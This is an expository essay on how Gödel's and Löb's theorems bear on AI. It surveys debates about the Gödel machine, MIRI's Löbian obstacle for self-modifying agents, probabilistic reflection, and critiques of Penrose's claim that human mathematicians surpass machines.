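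Michael Roy Ames asked why this mattered to anyone who was not planning to build a Gödel machine. He wrote that people do not break down when they meet such puzzles, because they accept a reasonable amount of doubt and check their ideas against the world. An AI's designer could make the permitted doubt as small as he liked. In this view, the difficulty comes from demanding complete proof. Researchers returned to that idea when they tried to replace proofs with probabilities.

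Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky was asking the machine to prove too much. In his view, it only had to prove that whenever the new verifier accepts P, either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted P. Wei Dai, who had also taken part in the 1999 argument about consciousness, gave a similar answer. He wrote that the reason to replace a theorem prover is to find proofs faster, so the machine only has to show that the new prover proves exactly the same theorems as the old one.

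A machine can often prove a statement of that kind, since the statement compares two programs and does not involve truth. Yudkowsky replied that Schmidhuber's rule requires a proof of higher expected utility, meaning better results on average. Doing the same thing faster is an improvement only if the thing is worth doing. He imagined a machine whose starting program repeatedly presses a button that gives the machine the equivalent of a nasty electric shock. Doubling the program's speed would give it twice as many shocks. To count a faster verifier as a gain, the machine would have to assume that its current verifier works, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems make that assumption dangerous to build in.

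Yudkowsky sketched a repair that uses two tests. To change anything except the verifier, the machine would prove that the change raises expected utility, assuming that the verifier accepts only correct theorems. To change the verifier, it would ignore utility and prove that the old verifier would accept every proof that the new one accepts. Yudkowsky was not sure that the assumption in the first test was permissible, and he warned that, because he had not formalised the idea, it might contain a catastrophic flaw. The repair would also make some parts of the machine permanent, which weakens Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can rewrite all of itself.

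Wei Dai thought the machine could do without separate compartments if the programmers chose axioms that let it prove a new verifier useful only by proving that it accepts the same proofs and works faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do that, and said he knew of no formal system for expected utility comparable to those for set theory or geometry. A shortcut that is usually right might be well worth having, but proving that it is probably useful looked to him like a new class of problem. Wei Dai also conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements, and that it could not correct the programmers' mistake if they defined its goal carelessly. Yudkowsky called that "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell".

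*AI reflection problem* reopened this argument some years later, after Yudkowsky had spoken about it at a 2011 conference. Some participants thought Wei Dai had solved the problem. One objected that his solution lets the machine copy its theorem prover but not its rule for making decisions. The machine can show that the copy is as reliable as the original, but if it approves the copy on that basis, it is assuming without proof that the original is reliable, which its rule forbids. This objection seems right, and it explains why the two sides talked past each other in 2004. Yudkowsky was asking what grounds a machine could have for relying on a verifier, and Wei Dai had shown how to preserve one.

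Goertzel also suggested giving up consistency, though he recognised the risks. An AI that tolerates contradictions can reach conclusions that do not follow from its original axioms, through chance or contact with the world. Yudkowsky agreed that one contradiction should not lead an AI to believe everything. But he thought that an actual contradiction always indicates a mistake, and that a system gains nothing by proving more through inconsistency unless the extra conclusions tend to be true. Marttila and Finney had discussed such a system on the Extropians list in 1997 as a model of human mathematicians, but it is a much less attractive basis for trusting a successor.

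Paul Fidika drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a puzzle about random strings, which no shorter program can print. If an AI is asked to print the first random string of length n, where n is greater than the combined length of the AI's program and the request, whatever it prints is wrong, because the AI and the request together form a shorter program that prints that string. Fidika argued that an AI cannot overcome this limit by rewriting itself and must therefore draw on its environment to improve, which would rule out a sudden leap to superintelligence. The puzzle is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. As he noted, the limit applies to any computable intelligence, including people, and an AI that can never print that string may still become far better at engineering or persuasion.

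Fidika also quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky came close to stating the later form of the problem. Suppose Theory-1 includes the assumption that a weaker theory, Theory-0, is consistent. A prover using Theory-1 could then approve a successor using Theory-0, but that successor could not approve any further rewrites.

### The Löbian obstacle

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and turned more of its effort to mathematics. That year Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked at Google, set out the problem in a long technical paper, and Yudkowsky presented a draft on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails to tile, for a reason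 they called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent A runs a factory and reasons in a theory T. It acts only after proving in T that the action is good, by some exact definition of "good". A is deciding whether to build a faster successor, B, which would follow the same rule and use the same theory.

1. A can read B's program. T therefore proves: "if B performs an act, then T proves that the act is good".
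2. To approve B, A needs T to prove something stronger: "if B performs an act, then the act is good".
3. The missing link is the statement "if T proves that the act is good, then it is good". A needs this for every act that B might perform.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement about a particular act only if T already proves that the act is good.
5. So this argument lets A approve B only if every act B might perform is one that T already proves to be good.

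This makes building B almost pointless. B is useful because it will think faster than A and handle situations that A has not foreseen. If A has to establish in advance that each of B's possible acts is good, A has to do B's work itself.

The obstacle remains even for obviously terrible acts. Suppose T proves that burning down the factory is not good. B will burn it down only if T also proves that burning it down is good, which would make T inconsistent. A can deduce from this that B will burn down the factory only if T is inconsistent. To conclude that B will not burn it down, A would have to prove that T is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. A may find another reason why B will never do it, such as a lack of anything flammable, but it cannot rely on B's good judgement.

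The same difficulty arises if A builds nothing. The agent that runs the factory tomorrow is also a successor, even if its program has not changed, so an agent faces the obstacle even when it only has to justify leaving itself switched on.

Adding the missing statement to T as an axiom makes the problem worse. Logicians can construct a theory with axioms stating that anything it proves is true, but by Löb's theorem that theory proves every statement, including false ones. A would then burn down the factory, because the theory would prove that doing so is good.

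### Five generations

A theory can safely assert that a weaker theory is reliable. Following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the MIRI researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explained how an agent could use this fact in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014).

Let T0 be ZFC, the standard set theory. T1 is T0 plus the axiom "if T0 proves P, then P" for each statement P. T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. Mathematicians who accept a common assumption about very large infinite sets can prove all these theories consistent. If an agent uses T4 and its successor uses T3, the agent can infer P from the fact that T3 proves P, which is the link that A lacked.

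| Generation | Theory it uses | Theory it can allow its successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | T4 | T3 |
| Second | T3 | T2 |
| Third | T2 | T1 |
| Fourth | T1 | T0 |
| Fifth | T0 | None in the series |

The first agent can approve the second because T4 includes an axiom that whatever T3 proves is true. Each later agent can approve its successor for the same reason, until the fifth, which uses ordinary set theory. That theory has no axiom about the reliability of any theory in the series, so the fifth agent cannot use this argument to approve a sixth, and the series allows only four rewrites.

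Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts at T7 and can rewrite itself seven times. Starting higher only delays the limit, since an agent that begins at T1,000,000 and rewrites itself a thousand times a second runs out of rewrites in under 17 minutes. Each generation also has a weaker theory than its parent, although people would want a self-improving machine to become better at mathematics, or at least no worse.

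### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares studied agents with two parts. A clever but untrusted "suggester" proposes actions, and a simple verifier checks the proof that comes with each proposal. If the proof shows that the action is at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default. Even if the suggester is badly designed or hostile, the agent will do no worse than the default as long as the theory used for the proofs proves only truths.

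They then showed that such an agent can approve a successor with the same two parts if three conditions hold. The action must actually install the successor, the successor's default must be good enough, and the agent's theory must prove that whatever the successor's theory proves is true. The third condition leads to the Löbian obstacle. But they also found what they called the procrastination paradox, which is a reason to be careful about removing the obstacle.

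Imagine an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same position at the next step. If the agent fully trusts its own future reasoning, it can argue: "If I don't press the button now, at the next step I will either press it or have a proof that somebody will press it later. My proofs are correct, so somebody will press the button in either case, and I can safely wait." The agent can repeat this argument at every later step, so it never presses the button.

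An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot argue this way, because it cannot prove that its future proofs will be correct. Without a proof that waiting is safe, it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ordinary set theory avoids the paradox. A solution must therefore give an agent enough trust in its successors to approve obviously safe rewrites, but not so much that each generation can leave the work to the next.

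### An endless series of theories

Fallenstein had already found a way to avoid running out of theories. In the five-generation scheme, each theory justifies trust in the one below it, but the series ends. Fallenstein constructed an infinite series in which T0 justifies trust in T1, T1 justifies trust in T2, and so on. Every theory in the series proves only true statements. Because no theory justifies trust in itself, Löb's theorem does not apply, and the agent can justify any number of rewrites.

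The limitation is that each theory proves the next one reliable only for statements of the form "for every number n, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case. An example is "for every n, the AI does not destroy the world up to time n", provided that a program can compute what happens in that world. Many safety requirements have this form, but the goal in the procrastination paradox, that somebody presses the button at some time, does not.

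Fallenstein and Soares showed that some goals about reward fit too. They considered an agent that gives later rewards less and less weight, so that the total has a known upper limit. Comparing an action with the default involves two infinite sums, but the agent can replace that comparison with a series of finite checks. In each check, it adds up the reward from the action for some number of steps, adds the most that all later steps could contribute, and confirms that the total is at least the reward from the default over any number of steps. If every check succeeds, the action is at least as good as the default. The argument requires that a program can calculate the rewards and their weights, and an agent in the real world would rarely know its environment that well.

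Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also claimed only partial success. Their paper demonstrates technical ways around the obstacle, extends them to partly unknown but deterministic environments, and gives what they call a very crude version for probabilities. A parent agent can rely on what its successor has proved because a proof remains valid as the successor learns more, but new evidence may lower a probability on which the parent relied. They also had no good rule for an agent with limited time to think. Such an agent cannot find the best possible rewrite of itself, and it may accept poor ones if it settles for any that is good enough.

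On LessWrong, Yudkowsky said he wanted something like proof because small independent risks add up over many rewrites. He agreed that a realistic AI would look very different from the agents in the paper, and compared the work to describing how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess. That description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who cannot give it does not yet understand the problem. A commenter replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on one of them was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that an exact model, even a wrong one, lets people state what it fails to do.

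### Probabilities in place of truth

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to weaken the kind of self-knowledge an agent needs. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that no consistent language with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a version of the paradox "this sentence is false". Christiano thought a system might still be able to describe its own probabilities. He developed the idea with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász at a workshop in 2013, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

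The system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about those same probabilities. The central requirement is that if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system is certain that it does. For instance, if the probability is 0.7, the system is certain that it lies between 0.69 and 0.71.

Yudkowsky gave an example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), using the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A system that assigns it 20% makes it true and knows it, so it should have assigned 100%. A system that assigns it 80% makes it false, so it should have assigned 0%. The solution is to assign exactly 30% and be slightly unsure of having done so. The system is certain that the probability it assigned lies between 29.99% and 30.001%, but it gives only a 30% chance that the value is below 30%. That is also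 the chance that the sentence is true, so the system's beliefs are consistent. It can describe those beliefs to any precision short of perfect.

Christiano and his colleagues proved that some assignment of probabilities meets the requirement for all sentences at once. They used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that an assignment matching its own description exists but does not show how to compute it. After they released the draft, a reader noticed that the main theorem as printed was trivial, because a system using only the probabilities 0 and 1 could satisfy it. The statement was missing a symbol, but the proof established the stronger result.

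Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Nobody had a version that a computer could run, or had worked out how an agent would use it to approve a rewrite. Readers also found that the new requirement could allow bad decisions. One described an agent that can take a guaranteed 5 or make a bet that pays 10 with about 90% probability. The agent should bet, but the requirement also permits beliefs in which it is sure that it will take the 5 and thinks that it would probably lose if it bet. Such an agent takes the 5 and never discovers its mistake.

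In 2014 Fallenstein showed that the probabilistic system developed by Christiano and his colleagues is also subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as systems that rely on proof. The system was an advance in logic because it can describe its own beliefs in a way that Tarski's theorem forbids for truth. But a self-improving agent that relied on it would trust itself too much instead of too little.

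### The Gödel machine again

Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the Löbian obstacle applies to Schmidhuber's design. A Gödel machine cannot prove that another Gödel machine with the same theory is consistent, so it cannot use the obvious argument to approve one as its successor. It could switch to a machine with a weaker theory, but the result would be the same as in the five-generation scheme.

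A second problem affects rewrites that leave the verifier alone. The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on as it is. If it carries on, it will still be a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so an inconsistent machine might approve any policy, even, by luck, the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried about what happens when a Gödel machine replaces its verifier. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the machine has trouble proving that any change is an improvement.

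Schmidhuber's lever is an exception to this difficulty. He also allows a relaxed rule under which a rewrite need only be at least as good as carrying on. If pressing the lever earns the maximum reward from now on, nothing can beat it, and the machine can prove this without knowing whether its theory is consistent. The difficulty remains for most improvements, because they are not the best possible. The global optimality theorem is still correct, and a Gödel machine with true axioms will not make a rewrite that lowers its expected reward. But the design does not guarantee that the machine will improve itself in the ordinary cases for which Schmidhuber proposed it.

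Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem. Later work has moved further away from proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would preserve their design. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made any observations.

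## Do human mathematicians escape the limits of machines?

An agent that acts only on proof cannot establish that its own reasoning is reliable, which is why the Löbian obstacle is so hard to remove. Penrose's case against computer minds requires that people can do this. He argues that mathematicians can see that their methods of proof are sound, and that reasoning from this knowledge takes them beyond any formal system. In 1995 the journal *Psyche* ran a symposium on his book *Shadows of the Mind*, and most of the criticism concerned the logical half of the book. Penrose (1996) answered all nine commentators in a single reply.

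### Mathematicians' mistakes

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, thought the premise was plainly false. In *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (1995) (the star is Penrose's mark for an "unassailable" claim), he accepted that mathematicians do not use a procedure that they can know to be sound. He thought this was harmless to AI, because nobody should suppose that they use a sound procedure at all. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and nobody published the flaw until 1890. McDermott wrote that the mathematical community was in a state of contradiction for those eleven years, and he saw no reason to think that other periods were any better.

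Penrose had tried to exclude such mistakes by considering only unassailable claims. McDermott asked how anyone could identify these in practice. Publication in a good journal is not enough, and neither is a century without a correction, since some errors have gone unnoticed for longer. Because of Gödel's theorem, "unassailable" also cannot mean "provable in a certain formal system". McDermott concluded that people judge whether a claim is unassailable by a feeling, and he did not see how an informal standard could be guaranteed accurate.

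McDermott also objected to the step from "I am F" to "F is sound". A computer is a formal system in the sense that exact rules take it from one state to the next, but those rules do not make its conclusions true or even consistent. He described a program that answers any statement P by printing "P and not-P". The computer running it follows its rules exactly, yet everything it prints is a contradiction. The programmer could also make it give sensible answers about the shape of the earth and contradict itself on every other subject. So if someone showed McDermott a program and told him it was his own mind, he would have no reason to believe its conclusions were always correct.

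Penrose replied that such mistakes are correctable, and noted that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the proof that succeeded in 1976. He thought that McDermott had come close to the central point without noticing. Anyone who can guarantee that a set of rules is sound can also guarantee that its Gödel sentence is true, which the rules themselves cannot prove. Penrose concluded that a guaranteed standard must be informal and that no computation can capture it.

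This reply is about an ideal that mathematicians aim at, while the question was whether their brains are computers. Penrose saw this gap and granted that it might not seem unreasonable for mathematicians to be computers even if their ideal is beyond computation, but he asked how they could then come close to the ideal. Computers can approach a standard that no computation fully meets. For example, a program can run all other programs side by side and label each one "runs forever" until it stops. Every label is eventually right and stays right, so the program corrects all its mistakes. It still does not solve the halting problem, because there is no general way to tell whether a "runs forever" label is final. The ability to correct errors is therefore not evidence that a mind does more than compute.

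McDermott also considered what would follow if the mathematical community were perfectly reliable when given enough time. Suppose it has 500 years to decide whether a short program stops and another 500 to look for mistakes, and no wrong answer survives. Using an argument of Penrose's that he called "quite ingenious", McDermott showed that a computable community of this kind must leave some of these questions unanswered. But to write down one of them, someone would need a program that simulates the whole community and much of its surroundings, and would have to know that it never errs. McDermott thought that nobody could be sure of that. Penrose answered that this had little to do with his own argument, and repeated that some computational method should be able to remove the errors from a finite set of claims. Such a method exists for any finite set, since a program can contain a list of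 the right answers, but this helps Penrose only if people can also know that they have the right list.

### Confidence in the axioms

The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he wrote in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this opinion. He listed a series of technical errors. For example, Penrose had confused the consistency of a system with omega-consistency, a stronger property that nobody can express as the claim that a single computation runs forever. Feferman thought that the errors did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case. Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings of the book.

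Feferman's main objection was to Penrose's account of how people come to know that axioms are sound. According to Penrose, people understand what the axioms are about and see that the axioms are true. For set theory, this requires a definite totality of infinite sets for the axioms to describe, which exists whether or not anyone thinks about it. Philosophers call this view Platonism. Feferman said that few philosophers of mathematics held it. He quoted a 1930s lecture in which Gödel, later its most famous defender, said that this kind of Platonism "cannot satisfy any critical mind".

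Feferman pointed to another source of confidence: logicians can often show that one system is consistent if a second, more trustworthy system is. By this method, all the mathematics scientists use appears to need nothing stronger than Peano arithmetic. That weakens Penrose's warning that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were unsound, because someone can doubt the stronger axioms of set theory without giving up any science.

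Penrose replied that his argument uses only claims that a particular computation runs forever. Each such claim is true or false whatever one thinks about infinite sets, so the argument needs only a very weak Platonism. This answers the doubt about whether the claims have a definite meaning, but it does not explain how people know that the axioms are reliable. Feferman explained that a system with enough arithmetic proves only true claims of this kind if and only if it is consistent. To trust what set theory proves about computations, a mathematician must therefore know that set theory is consistent, and Penrose's reason for believing this is again that people understand what sets are.

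John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that Penrose was using two kinds of reasoning that he implicitly denied to machines. One is reasoning about theories in general, and the other is "nonmonotonic" reasoning, which reaches conclusions that later information may overturn, for instance by preferring the simplest explanation. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) suggested that mathematicians had come to accept the axiom of choice, a once disputed principle of set theory, through nonmonotonic reasoning.

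McCarthy's example of a robot that must work out whether it knows someone's telephone number shows how a machine can function despite Gödel's theorem. To conclude that it does not know the number, the robot has to show that no number follows from its beliefs. But if its beliefs were inconsistent, every number would follow, so the robot seems to need a proof of its own consistency. McCarthy instead has the robot conclude only that, if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them. It can then ask someone for the number without having proved that its beliefs are consistent.

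Penrose mentions McCarthy only in passing when he discusses Gödel, but his discussion contains an answer to half of McCarthy's objection. The robots in *Shadows* may think about theories, infinite sets or anything else, and Penrose restricts only the claims that they certify. He has no similar answer to the other half, which concerns nonmonotonic reasoning. If mathematicians accept their axioms for reasons that new evidence could overturn, they can have very good grounds for trusting them but not the certainty that his argument requires.

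### Reasoners that are not computers

Penrose's solution assumes that a mind that is more than a computer could be certain of its own soundness. Daryl McCullough of ORA Corporation argued in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995) that it could not. He began with an example from logic, in which every true statement of arithmetic is added to ordinary set theory as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, yet the theory cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem applies because the theory can describe its own theorems, whether or not a computer could list them.

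McCullough then imagined an experiment with people. A subject has one button marked "yes" and one marked "no", and the experimenter asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" Either button gives a wrong answer. A truthful subject pushes neither, so he knows that the correct answer is "no" but cannot give it.

Next, the experimenter replaces the buttons with probes that read the subject's beliefs and flash a "yes" or "no" light. The question becomes "Will the 'no' light flash?" The subject can no longer know the answer privately. If he believes the answer is "no", the "no" light flashes and he is wrong. So if all his beliefs are true, the "no" light will not flash, but he cannot believe this without making it false. He also cannot correctly believe that all his beliefs are true, because he could then work out that the "no" light will not flash. This holds however hard he thinks, and whether or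 not his brain is a computer.

According to McCullough, the same reasoning threatens Penrose's hope for a new physics of the mind. A complete mathematical theory of the brain, even a non-computable one, would let people write a Gödel sentence for ideal human reasoning. If people had to believe that they were sound, they would have to believe that sentence too, and would contradict themselves. So either people cannot be certain that they are sound, or no mathematical theory can describe the brain, and Penrose wants to deny both of these conclusions.

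Chalmers was more generous to Penrose than McDermott had been. He granted that people's underlying mathematical ability may be sound even if they sometimes make mistakes, but denied that they could tell this by inspecting the program behind it. The program might simulate a whole brain, taking in a statement and eventually answering yes or no. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could see whether they were valid. Penrose replied that he had meant to show only that such a program was very implausible. He added that AI researchers would at least know the procedures they had used to produce it.

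The argument from "I am F" avoids this difficulty, because the reasoner does not inspect F. She infers that F is sound from her certainty that she herself is sound. Chalmers's diagnosis, which he developed in discussions with McCullough, is that this certainty leads to a contradiction without any help from F. It applies to a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic and meets four conditions:

- If she can establish a statement, she can establish that she believes it.
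- She knows that if she believes A and believes "if A, then B", she believes B.
- She knows that if she believes a statement, she believes that she believes it.
- She is certain that she never believes a contradiction.

Gödel's method supplies a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G".

1. Suppose she believes G. Since she knows what G amounts to, she also believes that she does not believe G.
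2. By the third condition, she believes that she does believe G.
3. She therefore believes a contradiction.
4. She can follow this reasoning herself, so she can establish that if she believes G, she believes a contradiction.
5. She is certain that she never believes a contradiction. She can therefore establish that she does not believe G, and this is what G amounts to, so she has established G.
6. By the first condition, she can now establish that she believes G. This contradicts step 5.

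The first three conditions are the three facts used to prove Löb's theorem, with "she believes" in place of "F proves". The proof does not require that a program could list her beliefs. Penrose had assumed both that the reasoner is certain of her soundness and that she is a formal system, and when he reached a contradiction he rejected the second assumption. Chalmers rejects the first, because it produces a contradiction by itself. He concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

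Penrose answered by imagining a reasoner that does trust itself. This oracle gives a correct verdict on every claim that a particular computation runs forever, and gives no verdict on anything else. Privately, it may be certain that all its verdicts are correct. For this oracle, G would mean "the oracle does not endorse G". No computation can reproduce the oracle, so G is not a claim about a computation and the oracle never has to judge it. If a program produced the verdicts, G would be a claim about a computation and the contradiction would return. Penrose therefore thought he had been right to blame computation.

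The example is consistent, but the oracle differs from a mathematician because its verdicts do not depend on its private thoughts about its own reliability. The mathematician in Penrose's argument decides that a Gödel sentence is true by reasoning from "my methods are sound". That premise is then one of her methods, and she has to trust it as much as the verdicts that rest on it. If she is certain that none of this reasoning ever leads to a contradiction, she meets Chalmers's conditions again, whether or not she is a computer.

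Logicians who tried to write out Penrose's argument in full found similar problems. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that it seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. Restricting these notions in the usual ways either invalidates the reasoning or requires further assumptions. According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. Penrose's overall strategy works in one reasonable theory, but only by relying on a feature the paper calls pathological.

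### What can be proved about Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had claimed less than Penrose, only that either the mind surpasses every machine or some arithmetical problems are absolutely unsolvable. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner asked which of these claims anyone can prove. He considered only the mathematical output of an idealised mind and stated his assumptions in a formal system called EAT, which combines arithmetic with rules about truth and what the ideal mind can know.

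The rules deliberately favor Penrose. The ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic, even though most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It also knows whatever follows from what it knows. Everything it knows is true, and when it knows something, it knows that it knows it. It knows these rules too, so in EAT it is certain of its own soundness, which Chalmers thought impossible. EAT avoids his contradiction by limiting how sentences can refer to what the mind knows.

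The logician William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction from these assumptions, so Gödel had good reason to call it mathematically established. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also worked out how EAT treats three claims that the ideal mind is a machine:

| Claim | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some machine has the same mathematical output as the mind | Consistent with EAT |
| The mind knows that some machine has the same output | Consistent with EAT |
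| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to have the same output | Contradicts EAT |

A mind could therefore know that it is a machine without being able to know which one, just as a person can know that somebody holds the winning lottery ticket without knowing who. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have had an argument against the third claim and mistaken it for an argument against the first. The first claim is consistent with EAT, so nobody can refute it from these assumptions, even though they allow the mind to be certain of its own soundness.

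Lucas and Penrose's conclusion also requires that the ideal mind can tell whether any given formal system is sound. In 2018, Koellner gave the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program runs forever. If it were false, the program would stop, Peano arithmetic could prove that it stops, and the enlarged system would contradict itself. The enlarged system is therefore consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew in 2018 whether it was. A mind that could settle every question of this kind could solve the halting problem, so anyone who assumes such a mind has already assumed that people surpass machines.

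Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examined Penrose's argument from "I am F", which requires a notion of truth that can apply to statements about truth. He supplied one in a system called DTK, where paradoxical sentences count as neither true nor false. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable and Penrose's argument is invalid. Neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted there, even with stronger rules about knowledge. Gödel had hoped that a solution to the paradoxes would allow a proof that the mind is not a machine. DTK offers the kind of solution he wanted but does not yield that proof.

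Corradini and Galvan (2022) defended part of Penrose's reasoning in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. They argued that the two steps Koellner rejected become legitimate if they concern only arithmetic. Even then, the conclusion is weaker than Penrose's. If a formal system can derive all the arithmetical truths people can know, then people can know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive.

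*A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2024) later concluded that the mind and any formal system must differ somewhere, but that the machine may be ahead in mathematics. It added that people could not know such a machine's system to be consistent. This goes too far, because the proof assumes that a consistent system proves only truths of arithmetic. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a counterexample. People cannot know the new axiom, because it is false, but they can know that the enlarged system is consistent if they know that Peano arithmetic is. The claim does hold for statements that a computation runs forever, since a consistent system never proves a false one. The paper's conclusion still does not give Penrose the difference he was looking for, because it allows machines to be better at mathematics.

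### What machine mathematics can show

Programs can find and check proofs in a formal system, but such proofs do not refute Penrose's formal claim, however important the theorems are. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms and rules, so everything it accepts is a theorem of one formal system. Penrose argued that for any sound formal system, mathematicians can see some truth that the system cannot prove, and he never denied that such systems have deep theorems. Mathematicians who trust the checker's axioms can still assert that those axioms are consistent, which the axioms alone cannot prove. A program can assert this too, and can repeat the mathematicians' reasons for it, but Penrose would deny that it understands them.

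However, a program that solves major open problems defeats the practical inference that machines lack the insight needed for such work. Penrose expected that careful enough questioning would usually expose a computer without genuine understanding. He also did not believe that a computer could talk as fluently as the robot in his dialogue, but chatbots now do. Even Feferman, who rejected the Gödelian argument, thought that machines could not share the understanding essential to mathematicians' work. He contrasted the "heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration" that mathematicians use to find proofs with a mechanical search through every possible proof.

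A search of that kind would not reach a research-level proof in the lifetime of the universe. A program that finds one must therefore have some computable way of choosing promising ideas. If this doesn't count as insight, then a program can solve open problems without insight. The program doesn't have to be infallible either. McDermott thought Penrose had given no evidence against future programs "just as good, and just as fallible, as human mathematicians".

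Penrose thought that people reach mathematical truths through understanding, so machines without it should fail to reach them. If a machine succeeds, people can still question the value of its success. A person who solves a famous problem usually understands something new and can explain it to others, but a computer can confirm every step of a proof that nobody can explain. This does not support the view that minds are more than computers, because people could be left without an explanation even if the machine understood its proof perfectly.

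### Systems that people trust

A recent theorem appears to give people back an advantage. Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California released it in September 2025, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, and published the paper in 2026. They define three properties of an AI system. It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know". It is trusted if a group of people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person can provide a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

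Their main example is a system A that judges whether programs stop on every input. They describe a "Gödel program" that takes as input the text of a program P and a record of A's work on P.

1. The Gödel program checks the record. If it is a genuine record and ends with A's verdict that P always stops, the Gödel program runs P on this same input and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise it stops immediately.
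2. If A is accurate, the Gödel program always stops, because it runs only programs about which A has correctly said that they always stop.
3. Suppose A says that the Gödel program itself always stops. Someone could then give the Gödel program its own text and the record of that verdict. It would have to run itself on the same input and give an output different from its own, which is impossible.
4. An accurate A therefore never says that the Gödel program always stops. But people who trust A can follow step 2 and conclude that it does.

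A similar argument applies to whether a program stops within a time limit. For any limit, there is a program that people who trust A can quickly show will not stop within it, while A needs almost all of that time to find out. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give approximately correct probabilities instead of certain answers. By covering time limits and probabilities, the result goes further than Penrose's argument.

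This proof relies on people's trust in A, whereas Penrose's argument relied on mathematicians knowing that their own methods are sound. Step 2 begins with "if A is accurate", and people reach the conclusion only because they assume that A is. Panigrahy and Sharan say that this assumption may rest on proofs, tests or both, and that it may be mistaken. If it is, the people's proof has a false premise. Because the theorem requires only an assumption, and one about another system, Chalmers's contradiction does not arise.

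A second program that also assumes A is accurate can reach the same conclusion about the Gödel program, although the same construction will produce a different program that defeats the second one. The theorem therefore distinguishes a system from anyone who trusts it, and both can be machines. A person can also be in the system's position. In McCullough's experiment with the buttons, an experimenter who trusts the subject to be truthful can say that he will not push "no", but the subject cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim to show that human reasoning surpasses every AI, and they note that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also much stricter than the ordinary one, because a system that misses a single problem does not meet it.

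### What would settle the question

McCullough observed that Penrose never identifies a task that people can do and no computer can. Such a task would be the most direct evidence for his view, but no list of human successes could prove that no computer could do the task, because a program can reproduce any finite list. Penrose accepts that observation alone cannot show whether nature is computable. He compares the problem to determinism, which nobody can observe directly. Physicists can still test a deterministic theory in other ways and, if it passes, accept what follows from it. To establish his view this way, physicists would have to find and confirm a non-computable theory, and biologists would have to show that mathematical thought depends on the process it describes.

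The strongest evidence against Penrose would be a detailed simulation of a mathematician's brain, running on an ordinary computer, that did mathematics as well as the mathematician. A machine that proposed new axioms, and gave reasons that convinced mathematicians to accept them, would test his claim less completely but could come sooner. Penrose argues that moving from trusting one system to accepting something beyond it takes understanding. Even a difficult proof from existing axioms would not test that step.

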